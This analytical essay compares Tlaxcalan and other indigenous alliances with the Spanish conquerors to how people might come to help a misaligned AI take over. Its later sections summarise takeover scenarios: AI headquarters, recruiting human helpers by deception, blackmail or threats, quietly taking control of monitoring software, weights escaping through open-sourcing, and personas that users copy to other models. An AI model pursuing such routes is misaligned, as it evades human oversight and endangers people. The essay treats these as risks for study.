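The Tlaxcalans were winning the war that followed, but Hassig notes that their losses were heavy and that they had seen Spanish weapons break up infantry formations. A few hundred Spaniards would be worth far more fighting in front of a large Tlaxcalan army than dead. Waiting was also risky. Moctezuma's envoys were visiting Cortés to prevent an alliance, and Bueno Bravo thinks the Tlaxcalans feared that Cortés would join the Mexica instead.

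Domestic politics also favoured peace with the Spaniards. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king, and two competed for control. Maxixcatl ruled Ocotelolco, which had the main market. The elderly Xicotencatl ruled Tizatlan, which dominated the army, and his son, Xicotencatl the Younger, was the commanding general. A quick victory would have strengthened the general and his province, so Maxixcatl had reason to favour peace whatever he thought of the Spaniards.

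The rulers sealed the alliance in the customary way, by offering their daughters in marriage. The elder Xicotencatl gave one to Cortés, who passed her on to his captain Pedro de Alvarado. Nguyen cites Díaz's report that most of Tlaxcala paid her reverence and brought her presents. The Tlaxcalans probably thought they had made the Spaniards their kin, with the obligations of kinship, but the Spaniards probably didn't see it that way.

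Tlaxcala still valued its alliance with the Spanish after their defeat in 1520. When the survivors reached the first Tlaxcalan town, the people there made them pay for food in gold. But Tlaxcala's rulers rejected the Mexica peace offer, and Bueno Bravo believes the deciding factor was the prosperity Tlaxcala had enjoyed since joining Cortés. The rulers also demanded more in return for their help, as described below.

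### Fear: Cholula

Cholula, a former ally of Tlaxcala, had gone over to the Mexica within the previous year or two. In October 1519 Cortés gathered its nobles in a courtyard and had them killed. He reported more than 3,000 dead in the city. The Spanish version of the disputed plot against him includes a hidden Mexica army, which Hassig doubts because Moctezuma could hardly have assembled one and sent it there in time.

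Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans were behind the massacre at Cholula. The city was not on the way to Tenochtitlan, and an attack on it would test the Spaniards' loyalty, make peace between them and Moctezuma much harder, and remove a hostile city a day's march from Tlaxcala. Maxixcatl also had relatives among the Cholulan nobility who had lost influence when the city changed sides. The early writers disagree about who proposed the detour. Muñoz Camargo and two others name the Tlaxcalans, but Cortés wrote that Moctezuma's envoys had insisted on it. Hassig's account explains how the Tlaxcalans gained from the massacre, but that doesn't prove they planned it.

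Whatever the cause, fear spread quickly. Bueno Bravo writes that many towns then joined the Spaniards without a fight, and that some close to the Mexica met Cortés secretly to offer help. A new ruler took the throne in Cholula and allied with Cortés.

Cholulans joined the Spaniards' attack on Tepeaca in the summer of 1520. If fear alone had kept Cholula on the Spanish side, we would expect it to have deserted that July, when the Spaniards were weak and wounded. One explanation for its loyalty is that the massacre had changed who governed the city, and the new rulers could expect to fall if the Mexica won.

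### A disputed throne: Texcoco

Ixtlilxochitl, the Texcocan prince who had rebelled before the Spaniards came, still wanted the throne. By 1521 Texcoco's legitimate king, Coanacoch, was in Tenochtitlan with loyal troops. Hassig thinks Coanacoch might have driven out Ixtlilxochitl's faction if the Spaniards had left. Ixtlilxochitl therefore needed Cortés to stay in the valley, and Cortés needed a secure base there.

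The lords of Coatlichan, Huexotla and Atenco, towns that paid tribute to Texcoco, also took advantage of the quarrel. They submitted to Cortés soon after the king's supporters fled, even though the Mexica had offered them incentives to remain loyal. They handed the Mexica envoys over to Cortés, partly to make up for having fought him before, and after that they could not easily return to the Mexica side.

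Civil wars of this kind split families. Cortés asked the emperor to imagine what the people of Tenochtitlan felt when they saw friends, relatives, and even fathers and sons coming to attack them.

### The likely winner: the lake cities

Xochimilco and its neighbours on the southern lake supplied most of Tenochtitlan's food during the first weeks of the siege and sent war canoes to defend the city. Cortés's army had burned Xochimilco in April 1521, and after further attacks by Chalco the lake cities submitted together on 20 June, according to *La traición de los Xochimilcas* (García Garagarza, 2021).

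García Garagarza retells what happened next from the Florentine Codex. Indigenous scholars compiled this history under a Spanish friar, using the memories of people who had been inside the besieged city. Messengers from the lake cities told the Mexica ruler, Cuauhtemoc, that a fleet of canoes had come to help him. He thanked them with a large vessel of chocolate. Hours later, the new arrivals were killing men, raping women and loading children into canoes to sell as slaves. Mexica warriors stopped some of the canoes and brought the captives to Cuauhtemoc.

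Mayehuatzin, ruler of the lake city of Cuitlahuac, was one of the lords beside Cuauhtemoc. His people had chosen another lord while he was away. Cuauhtemoc handed him a knife, and Mayehuatzin killed four of his own former subjects. The Mexica sacrificed the other captives and then massacred the men of the island's Xochimilcan community. This story comes from the Mexica, who were the victims of the betrayal, so it may make the betrayal look more calculated than it was. But the looting is hard to explain as a war of liberation.

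The Mexica tried to outbid Cortés. Cuauhtemoc offered his tributaries a year's tax relief and later made similar offers. His promises were worth little because he might not last the year. He was the third ruler in about twelve months, and a ruler's death had always been dangerous for an empire that relied on personal submission to the ruler.

Some towns joined even when the Spaniards were not winning. After the near-disaster at Iztapalapa, the lords of Otumba and four other cities joined Cortés in exchange for protection from Mexica reprisals. They may have expected him to win the war anyway, but they were also asking for help against the Mexica, who were still attacking them.

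### Plunder and status: the later campaigns

After 1521, the old quarrel with the Mexica could no longer be a reason to fight, but Tlaxcalans still went with Cortés to Pánuco, on the Gulf coast, in 1522 and with Alvarado to Guatemala in 1524. Several thousand went north-west with Nuño de Guzmán, a notoriously brutal governor, in 1530.

Plunder was one attraction. During the fighting around the lake, Cortés's allies took whatever they wanted and nobody could stop them. Allies could also gain status. The Lienzo de Tlaxcala shows Tlaxcalan warriors carrying Spanish swords, which Nguyen describes as a reward for men who fought well. A few local leaders received horses, and Tlaxcalan nobles could obtain licences from the viceroy to bear arms, ride horses and dress like Spaniards (Díaz Serrano 2005, *De valerosos guerreros a notables súbditos*).

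These campaigns are weaker evidence of free choice than the alliance of 1519. The Tlaxcalans could still refuse to give Cortés warriors in 1520, but by 1530 they were subjects of the Spanish king, and refusing his governor carried a different risk.

### Grievance against the Incas: the Huanca and the Cañari

In Peru, the Spaniards gained most of their early allies because of the recent civil war. The Huanca had been under Inca rule for a few generations and had supported Huáscar, the brother whom Atahualpa defeated. Atahualpa's generals then occupied their valley. When Pizarro marched through in 1533, he had just killed Atahualpa and was fighting those generals, so the Huanca could treat him as an ally against an army already on their land.

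The Cañari had suffered more. They had also sided with Huáscar, and Atahualpa killed a large part of their men in revenge. The chronicler Pedro Cieza de León, who passed through in the 1540s, heard that there were fifteen women for every man. Even if that ratio was greatly exaggerated, the Cañari who joined the Spanish march on Quito in 1534 had a recent massacre to avenge and an older resentment of Inca conquest.

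Both peoples were fighting one Inca faction more than the empire itself. Several Inca nobles also fought for the Spaniards because they had belonged to the same losing side.

### Xicotencatl the Younger

Xicotencatl the Younger, the general who had nearly won the war of 1519, was the best-known opponent of the alliance. When Tlaxcala's rulers decided on peace, he refused four orders to stop fighting. The rulers then told the army not to obey him. Chichimecateuctli, who commanded Maxixcatl's troops, withdrew, and so did the soldiers from Huejotzingo, a neighbouring city allied with Tlaxcala. This left Xicotencatl with too few men to continue.

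He argued against the alliance again in July 1520, when the defeated Spaniards came back, and lost again. Cortés later hanged him for desertion. In the usual account, he had slipped away from Texcoco on the night he arrived with his army. Tlaxcala's rulers accepted the execution because they also executed deserters.

Hassig thinks the charge was a pretext. He argues that Cortés never mentioned the desertion or the execution, and that the detailed story comes from Díaz, who wrote nearly sixty years later. A traitor who wanted to join the Mexica could have gone straight to Tenochtitlan. Xicotencatl supposedly left his whole army behind, and his rival Chichimecateuctli noticed his absence but his own men did not. Cortés also punished nobody for the far larger desertions that summer.

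Maxixcatl had died of smallpox in 1520, and his heir was a boy of twelve or thirteen. This left the general Xicotencatl and his father as the strongest party in Tlaxcala, which made them a danger to Cortés whatever they intended. Cortés waited until the ship parts and most of the Tlaxcalan troops had reached Texcoco, because a quarrel with Tlaxcala would then do him less harm. Then he removed Xicotencatl, and Chichimecateuctli stood to replace him.

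This explains the timing well, but Hassig has no witness to a plot. He also claims that Xicotencatl was pursuing power within Tlaxcala and had no particular objection to the Spaniards. That claim relies partly on the lack of any recorded action by Xicotencatl against the alliance in the four months or so after Maxixcatl's death, when he was best placed to act. But Xicotencatl may have changed his mind, or been waiting. An exhibition text from UT Libraries gives the more traditional view that he led his warriors to the siege unwillingly.

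He saw that the alliance was strengthening his rivals, and this led to his death. Later Mexicans turned him from a traitor into a national hero and credited him with foreseeing Spanish domination, though there is little evidence that he did.

The Spaniards' allies were therefore often factions that had won an internal dispute. Tlaxcala, Cholula, Texcoco and Cuitlahuac all had leaders or nobles on the losing side, and the Spaniards helped the winning factions stay dominant. When Maxixcatl died, Cortés recognised his son and, according to Bueno Bravo, chose regents who supported the Spanish cause.

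### What the allies could know

By the time the main allies committed to the siege, they knew a good deal about the Spaniards. They had seen them win battles and lose one badly. They knew that horses could die, that Spaniards could starve, and that an army of a few hundred needed local food and porters to move. They had also seen the Spaniards massacre people at Cholula and kidnap a ruler who had received them as guests, so they had no grounds for thinking Cortés gentle or especially honest.

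The allies misjudged the kind of rule that would follow. David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press, explains that they expected indirect rule, the kind they knew from the Mexica, but Spain was beginning to impose direct control over politics, religion and economies. The allies probably thought that even if things went badly, they would be exchanging a strong overlord nearby for a weaker one with a few hundred men.

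Alliances in the region were also easy to leave. Huejotzingo had gone over to the Mexica in 1512 and returned to Tlaxcala's side in 1517. And there was an encouraging precedent for overthrowing an empire with outside help. The Mexica had paid tribute to the city of Azcapotzalco for about a century, until a succession war there let them find allies and destroy its power in 1428. Over the following decades, the Mexica took control of the winning alliance. Anyone who remembered that might have worried about which partner would dominate this time, but the obvious candidates were Tlaxcala and Texcoco.

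The allies were much less able to foresee the epidemics. By the time of the siege, everyone had seen one terrible smallpox outbreak, but nobody, including the Spaniards, could have known that others would follow for generations. The allies had also watched ships bring more Spaniards, but they could not know how many people Spain could send or how many would settle.

The most useful warning would have come from the Caribbean. Spaniards had been settling on Hispaniola since the 1490s. By 1514, before smallpox arrived, forced labour, violence and hunger had reduced its indigenous population from at least 100,000, and possibly several times that, to fewer than 30,000 by a Spanish count. About 150 of Cortés's porters were indigenous servants from Cuba, who knew about the Caribbean at first hand. But there is no sign that the Tlaxcalan rulers learned anything from them, and few people could have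 translated between them.

A simple comparison shows how much this mattered. Suppose the rulers of Tlaxcala put the chance that the Mexica would conquer them at q if they stayed alone, with a loss of M. If they joined the Spaniards, there was a chance p that the Spaniards would end up dominating them, with a loss of S. Leaving aside the possibility that they would join and lose the war, they should have joined if

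pS < qM.

If they thought q was 1/2 and p was 1/10, joining was the better choice unless Spanish rule would be more than five times as bad as Mexica rule. If p was really 9/10, joining was better only if Spanish rule would be less than about 56% as bad as Mexica rule. These numbers are invented, but they show how people could reasonably choose an alliance that, with the same aims and better information, they would have rejected.

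In June 1521, the lake cities had to choose between submitting to Cortés immediately and being attacked by his army and the Chalca at the same time, so the future had little influence on their decision. Even if every group had feared Spanish rule, any group that resisted before its neighbours did would have taken a large risk.

The indigenous states did not think of themselves as having a common interest. Hassig writes that there were no "Indian versus Spanish interests" at the time, only those of Tlaxcala, Texcoco, the Mexica and so on. To a Tlaxcalan in 1519, uniting against the Spaniards would have meant helping the Mexica, who had been trying to starve his people, even though such an alliance seems the obvious choice in hindsight.

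### Tlaxcala's terms

In 1520 the Tlaxcalan rulers asked Cortés for freedom from tribute, a share of the plunder and control over neighbouring territory. Hassig lists Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca among the places they wanted to rule, although the first two were allies in the same war. Cortés apparently agreed, but no written text of the bargain is known, and later generations could only appeal to his word.

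| Date | What Tlaxcala gained or lost |
|---|---|
| 1535 | Charles V grants the title of Loyal City, a coat of arms and a guarantee that the province will remain directly under the Crown. An indigenous town council begins to govern. |
| 1540 | A delegation to Spain asks for release from labour service in the new Spanish city of Puebla. |
| 1552 | The council resolves to petition the emperor about cattle ranches on land that Spaniards have bought in the province. |
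| 1560 | The Crown takes tribute collection away from the council and gives it to the Audiencia, the royal high court. |
| 1562 | Delegates tell Philip II that Cortés's promises of land and freedom from tribute remain unkept. |
| 1591 | The viceroy grants noble status and freedom from taxes to Tlaxcalans who settle on the northern frontier. |

Being directly under the Crown was valuable because it meant the king would not give the province to a private Spaniard as an encomienda, a grant of the right to a community's tribute and, at first, its labour. Tlaxcalan leaders also learned to use the Spanish system. Díaz Serrano counts six Tlaxcalan delegations to Spain in the sixteenth century.

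The promise about tribute is more doubtful. *Indigenous Mexico* quotes a biographer of Cortés who wrote that Spain exempted the Tlaxcalans for nearly three hundred years. But Díaz Serrano, using the council's minutes, finds that Tlaxcala paid the king 8,000 fanegas (roughly 12,000 bushels) of maize. The minutes are better evidence than a biographer's general statement, so the exemption was at best incomplete.

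She also shows that "Tlaxcala" in these petitions often meant its nobles. Commoners paid tribute to the king and also owed maize and labour to their own lords. Many escaped the lords by switching from maize to cochineal, an insect that yields a valuable red dye. Some nobles, short of workers, then sold land to Spaniards, the outsiders the council was trying to keep away. When the Crown abolished the lords' tribute in the 1560s, the nobles protested in the name of the whole province.

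Even the settlers of 1591 had to bargain for their privileges, which they got by agreeing to move to a war zone. The viceroy wanted them to help pacify the frontier by farming beside the nomadic Chichimecas. In documents from between 1732 and 1808, Tlaxcalans were still reminding the Crown of their service to Cortés, according to the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*.

### Allies without such terms

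Huejotzingo had fought on the same side and did much worse. Ten years after the conquest, its people were in court against colonial officials over the goods and labour the officials had taken as tribute. The *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531* preserves part of their testimony in pictures. In 1538, the king ordered the return of two-thirds of the disputed tribute.

By 1560 Huejotzingo was in trouble again, and its leaders petitioned the king without success. In the Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain*, they wrote that officials now demanded 14,800 pesos a year as well as maize, up from 2,050 pesos. They described carrying wounded Spaniards on their backs, providing wood and pitch for the ships, and marching as far as Guatemala. They added that Cortés had promised to speak to the king for them, "but perhaps before you he forgot us".

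The council also told the king that the Tlaxcalans had fought badly, run away and resisted Christianity. Forty years after the war, the former allies were competing for Spanish favour by attacking each other's records. This rivalry is understandable, given how much a privilege was worth, but it made a joint demand less likely.

Groups that had submitted late or under threat had even less to bargain with. Xochimilco went to Alvarado as an encomienda. Ixtlilxochitl governed Texcoco for a while, but his descendant, the historian Alva Ixtlilxochitl, later complained that members of the royal family had to plough for a living and pay tribute like commoners.

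Some Andean allies obtained privileges. The Crown gave the Huanca lord Felipe Guacrapáucar a coat of arms in 1564, after he went to Spain to press his people's claims. Cañari who settled in Cuzco won exemption from tribute and served the Spanish authorities as guards. These privileges went to particular lords and communities, but most former Inca subjects paid tribute to Spaniards.

### The population collapse

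None of these bargains protected anyone from disease. After the smallpox of 1520, two more great epidemics struck central Mexico in 1545 and 1576, with smaller ones in between. Estimates of its population in 1519 range from about 5 million to 25 million, while estimates for the early seventeenth century are mostly between 1 and 2 million. The loss was therefore at least 60% and may have been over 90%. War, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. Cempoala, the first town to join Cortés, was almost deserted by 1600.

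The tribute each household owed also rose as people died, because officials were slow to reduce the amount a community owed. If 40,000 households shared a fixed quota of 8,000 fanegas, each owed a fifth of a fanega, and once only 10,000 households were left, each owed four-fifths.

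## Who might knowingly help a misaligned AI, and why?

The indigenous allies knew whom they were helping and against whom, even if they misjudged what would follow. A knowing helper of an AI understands that it is an AI and roughly what it is trying to do. Such a person could have much the same reasons as the allies: hatred of a rival, gain, fear, or a wish to be on the winning side. Two other possible motives, a belief that AI should succeed humanity and personal attachment to an AI, have little or no precedent in Mexico. There is more direct evidence about attachment than about the other motives, though nobody it describes came close to helping a takeover.

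### What an AI might want people for

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky points out that AIs run on servers, which people could shut down if they discovered a revolt. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies could rent or buy the property for them. Since it would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to detect what was going on or do anything about it.

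Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies by manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or by honestly promising to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. They could also give allies valuable inventions, or instructions for making a lot of money. Threats might work on political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. Karnofsky warns that the details are speculative.

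These allies would play a different role from the Tlaxcalans, who supplied Cortés with the soldiers he lacked. Karnofsky expects AIs to supply their own numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. A few thousand human helpers would add little to that number, but they could do things that AIs might not be able to do themselves, such as sign a lease.

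Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought about AI takeover since the 2000s, described a more political way for a misaligned AI to get human help in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. If the United States and its allies led in AI, a misaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control could approach a country that was behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It could offer advanced technology in return for workers, server farms and robot factories under the AI's control. Shulman cites Kokotajlo's conquistador analogy in support, and thinks it plausible that human factions, each trying to look after itself, would carry out much of humanity's subjugation.

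He adds that an AI would need fewer allies if it made each of them more effective. He cites the two Iraq wars, recalling casualty ratios of around 100 to 1 during the initial invasions, largely because American weapons were better aimed. If an AI made allied soldiers 100 times as effective, 10,000 of them could match a million opponents under Lanchester's linear law. Under the square law, they would need 100,000. The Spaniards did little to make the Tlaxcalans more effective, who mostly fought with their own weapons and methods. The East India Company's drilled sepoys are a better comparison.

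James Miller, who has also compared AI with Cortés, asks why an AI that would eventually be strong enough to win alone would bother with human allies. His answer is that competition with other AIs could push it to act before then. Several groups of AIs hoping to take over might be growing stronger at once. A group that waited would be less likely to lose to the humans, but a rival might attack first and seize the data centres. Cortés was in a similar hurry, because other Spaniards would gladly have conquered Mexico in his place.

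In symbols, let a be a group's chance of success if it attacks now and w its chance if it waits, and let r be the chance that a rival moves first in the meantime. If a failed attack and a rival's victory are equally bad for the group, it should attack now when

a > (1 − r)w.

With w at 0.8 and r at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.4. A group with a 30% chance of success would wait, but it would attack if human allies raised its chance to 50%. These numbers are made up, but they show how human helpers could lead to an earlier takeover attempt even if no AI would need them in the long run.

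### Motives the allies would have recognised

Rivalry between states is the motive with the closest historical match. Tlaxcala allied with the Spanish, who were dangerous strangers, because it already knew the Mexica were dangerous. A government afraid of falling permanently behind its rivals could reason the same way about a misaligned AI. Shulman expects an AI's offers to tempt governments most when the great powers distrust each other, since that distrust would also have stopped them from cooperating on safety.

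Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He found it easier to imagine an AI pretending to be a criminal gang in need of servers. Shulman replied that an AI could make many arguments, including that some other country might accept the offer first. The reply is reasonable, but Tlaxcala knew more about the Spaniards than a modern government would know about an AI. It had nearly beaten them in battle and could expect to do as well again if they turned on it. A government could not test an AI in that way, and the AI might become far stronger soon after the deal.

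Gain is another motive that fits both the historical cases and AI. Cortés mostly offered his allies plunder, and the Company paid its sepoys wages. An AI could pay better than Cortés did. Shulman says the knowledge in an advanced AI might be worth as much as the planet. He also points out that North Korea already steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, and that an AI could use stolen money to hire people. But money better explains how an AI might find accomplices than how it might raise an army, since Shulman concedes that tens of billions of dollars would not build an army on the scale of a nation's.

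Fear led some towns to join Cortés after the massacre at Cholula, and later the lake cities. An AI could frighten people on a much larger scale. In one of Shulman's scenarios, an AI releases a disease for which it already has a countermeasure, and protects only those who surrender. In another, it uses hacked communications to find a particular leader and threatens to have him killed that day. Cortés could burn a town or hang a general in his own camp, but he could not reach a ruler in a distant city.

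Miller thinks terror would appeal mainly to an AI that was unsure of winning. An AI that could easily overpower everyone would have no use for it, but one that needed human cooperation might resort even to torture. If he is right, the AIs that depended most on human helpers would also be the most likely to terrorise people. Helpers recruited through terror would have strong reason to change sides once the threat looked weaker, so an AI could rely on them only while it maintained the threat.

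Most of the lake towns joined Cortés because he looked likely to win. Karnofsky's example of an honest promise, better treatment from whoever ends up in charge, would appeal to people for the same reason. However, an AI could not use this motive early on. The lake towns could see the brigantines and the army on the causeways, but an AI hiding from its developers cannot show undecided people its strength without also revealing it to the people who might switch it off. This kind of support would therefore start only once the AI had computers that nobody could easily shut down. It could then spread quickly, as it did around the lake in June 1521.

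### Belief that AI should succeed humanity

Nothing in the Mexican case matches this motive, since no allied ruler is known to have thought that the Spaniards deserved to replace his own people. The story that the Mexica took Cortés for a returning god isn't an example, because it concerns his enemies, and many historians now regard it as a later invention. Miller notes that people who adapted to Cortés's religion fared better, but that is a reason to convert after a conquest and doesn't explain why anyone helped bring it about.

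Some people do hold this belief about AI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued publicly that humanity should prepare for AI successors and not fear them. In an online debate about AI power-seeking, another writer suggested that people could think of themselves as members of a "sapient tribe" that includes machines. He imagined robots that behaved and felt exactly as humans do and lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth. He saw no more reason to object to this than to another group of humans getting rich.

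His argument covers only a peaceful and lawful handover, so someone who accepted it could still oppose an AI that lied or killed to gain power. Shulman similarly thinks a just society of humans and AIs would be a good future, and he excludes voluntary arrangements of that kind from his definition of takeover. Karnofsky responds to people who would welcome an AI victory that the winners would run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, which might give no weight to beauty or to preventing suffering. A believer in succession would therefore need to know a good deal about what a particular AI wanted before helping it, but the AI could lie about its goals to people already sympathetic to it.

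Surveys provide little evidence about how many people might knowingly help a misaligned AI. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* is part of a series on American public opinion about AI, especially AI that might be sentient. Support for banning the development of artificial sentience rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. In 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. These answers are compatible, since a person can oppose creating sentient machines and still want to protect any that exist.

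None of these questions is about whether AI should govern or replace people, so it would be a mistake to count the 38% as potential helpers, just as it would be to assume that supporters of animal welfare want animals in charge. But a plea for fair treatment would make sense to many of the 38%. Shulman imagines misaligned AIs making that plea to governments, arguing that they never elected the officials who control them.

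### Attachment to an AI

Some people might help a misaligned AI because they are attached to it, but this motive has only a weak parallel in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. No one joined the Spaniards out of fondness for them, and the marriages between Tlaxcalan noblewomen and Spanish captains sealed an alliance that both sides already wanted for other reasons.

Some people become fond of chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these users said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

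*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work. Many users also objected to losing their choice of model, whatever they felt about GPT-4o itself. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public.

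*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 posts written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the GPT-4o family. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was as good. A post could count under two headings. The average account posted about ten times, so this was a fairly small and committed group.

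The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called GPT-4o's retirement a "calculated breach of trust". In *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition, and that one woman told the BBC she had wept over the death of her AI husband, Barry. OpenAI defended the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If the service had, say, 500 million users, that would still be half a million people.

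This is very different from helping a takeover. The users openly asked a company, through petitions and hashtags, to keep selling them a product. They succeeded only once, in August 2025, when meeting their demand required little of OpenAI. The February 2026 campaign failed, although it was larger by Wu's count of posts.

Still, the campaign shows that people will take a model's side against its developer when the developer has doubts about the model. Wu records that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote in November 2025, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to open-source the model. Once a model's weights, the numbers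 it runs on, are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it. If a misaligned model had a following like this, its users could remove the main safeguard against it by winning the same demand, for reasons unrelated to its goals.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found a pattern that became common around April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o. A user would announce that a chatbot had "awakened" as a particular persona. Over the following weeks, the account would fill up with posts that the persona had largely written. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because many were preoccupied with spirals.

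The users often worked for their personas. Some spread what Lopez calls seeds, short prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others stored spores, files that would let a persona continue on another company's model. Some campaigned for AI rights or published manifestos, many of them explicitly meant for the training data of future models. A few posted plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly and unrealistic. She also saw personas exchange coded messages, which users apparently copied from one chatbot to another.

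A misaligned AI could want people to copy it to new machines, keep it running after its developer withdraws it, and try to influence its successors. In this respect, the users Lopez described came closer to Karnofsky's human allies than the #keep4o campaigners did. But the personas had no servers of their own and no workable plan, and it is unclear whether they had stable aims. Lopez went looking for such accounts, so her findings can't show how common they were. She also thought that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, which would limit how useful they could be.

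A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the comparison with parasites ignores what users believe. Users who think the persona is a sentient being in danger may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid, which the commenter called misguided altruism. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, accepts the comparison but notes that people had so far used it only to describe the phenomenon, not to predict anything. The commenter's reading is more worrying for recruitment, because altruism motivates capable people as well as vulnerable ones, and altruists will often make sacrifices that a hired accomplice would not.

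### Could an AI talk people into it?

Motives like these may be weak until someone encourages them. Cortés skillfully used his trick with the tribute collectors to turn the Totonacs' complaint into a rebellion. AI systems are already better than skilled people at changing minds in written conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debating champions who had helped choose the topics, had prepared for hours and stood to win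 up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage over human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. So the AI won mainly by making more claims, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

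The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded. In a follow-up about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

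Risking prison for an AI is a much larger step than giving up part of a pound to a well-known children's charity. The participants had agreed to take part and were being paid, and most people already approve of the cause. A recruiter would also need accomplices to stay loyal, and the follow-up suggests that one conversation doesn't achieve that. But a companion chatbot may talk with the same person every day for a year, which these experiments did not test. A recruiter with millions of conversations under way would also need only a tiny fraction of them to succeed. Shulman told Patel that people resist persuasion a great deal, and he counts it as one tool among several.

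### Each recruit may expose the plan

Matthew Barnett, who earlier argued that disease explained the conquests, has pointed out that an AI would take a risk merely by preparing a takeover, because somebody might expose the plan, and that the risk grows with the number of allies it needs. If each recruit independently has a chance p of giving the plan away, the chance that n recruits all keep the secret is

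(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each recruit has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, ten recruits have a 90% chance of keeping it, 69 have about a 50% chance, and a thousand have about a 1 in 23,000 chance. People who refuse to join can also leak. If one person in ten accepts and each approach carries a 1% risk of exposure, finding ten recruits takes about a hundred approaches, and the chance that none exposes the plan is 37%. Real leaks aren't independent, and the authorities may ignore the first few warnings. Still, it seems that an AI might secretly recruit the few people it needs to rent property but could not secretly recruit anything like Cortés's army.

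Cortés didn't have this problem. He used secrecy for particular tricks, but he negotiated with Tlaxcala while Moctezuma's envoys were in his camp. Once he had an army around him, the Mexica could not quickly get rid of him. An AI running on someone else's computers would be much more exposed. Shulman agrees that the earliest stages are the most dangerous for an AI, since large server farms are easy to find.

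For this reason his central scenario involves no recruits. AIs take control of the software that is supposed to monitor them and continue to behave well. People go on building data centres and robots for them, and hand over real power without knowing it. This answers Barnett but weakens the conquistador analogy, because an AI that needs no allies until it has won differs from Cortés, who relied on allies during the conquest.

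Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that misaligned AIs may be exposed too late. By then, an AI headquarters could have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Governments might know that the AIs there were gathering resources and behaving badly without knowing how serious the threat was.

Shulman also thinks AIs attempting a revolt would be in a harder position than the plotters of any historical coup or revolution, because training keeps rewarding them for doing well on whatever people can evaluate. That could include drafting good plans for suppressing an AI revolt. This is partly why, in 2023, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at only about one in four or one in five.

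Barnett concludes, more optimistically, that an AI that could legally own property and earn money might do better by working and trading than by attempting a takeover, since a takeover could fail and wars are wasteful. People who dealt with the AI would then be customers or employers, and there would be no takeover for them to help. This argument is convincing for an AI that would probably lose a fight, but it becomes less convincing as the AI grows stronger and its risk of failure shrinks.

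### Would anyone believe an AI's promises?

A helper would normally want something in return, and much of it would arrive only after the AI had won. Shulman accepts that people would find it hard to know whether an AI would keep its promises. He suggests it could hand over some things whose value people could check immediately, such as a working technology. He also thinks looking after its helpers would take very little of a victorious AI's resources, so promising this would not be absurd.

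People sometimes believe such promises for years when they shouldn't. Patel gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who convinced segregationist politicians that he was on their side. They helped him rise, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected.

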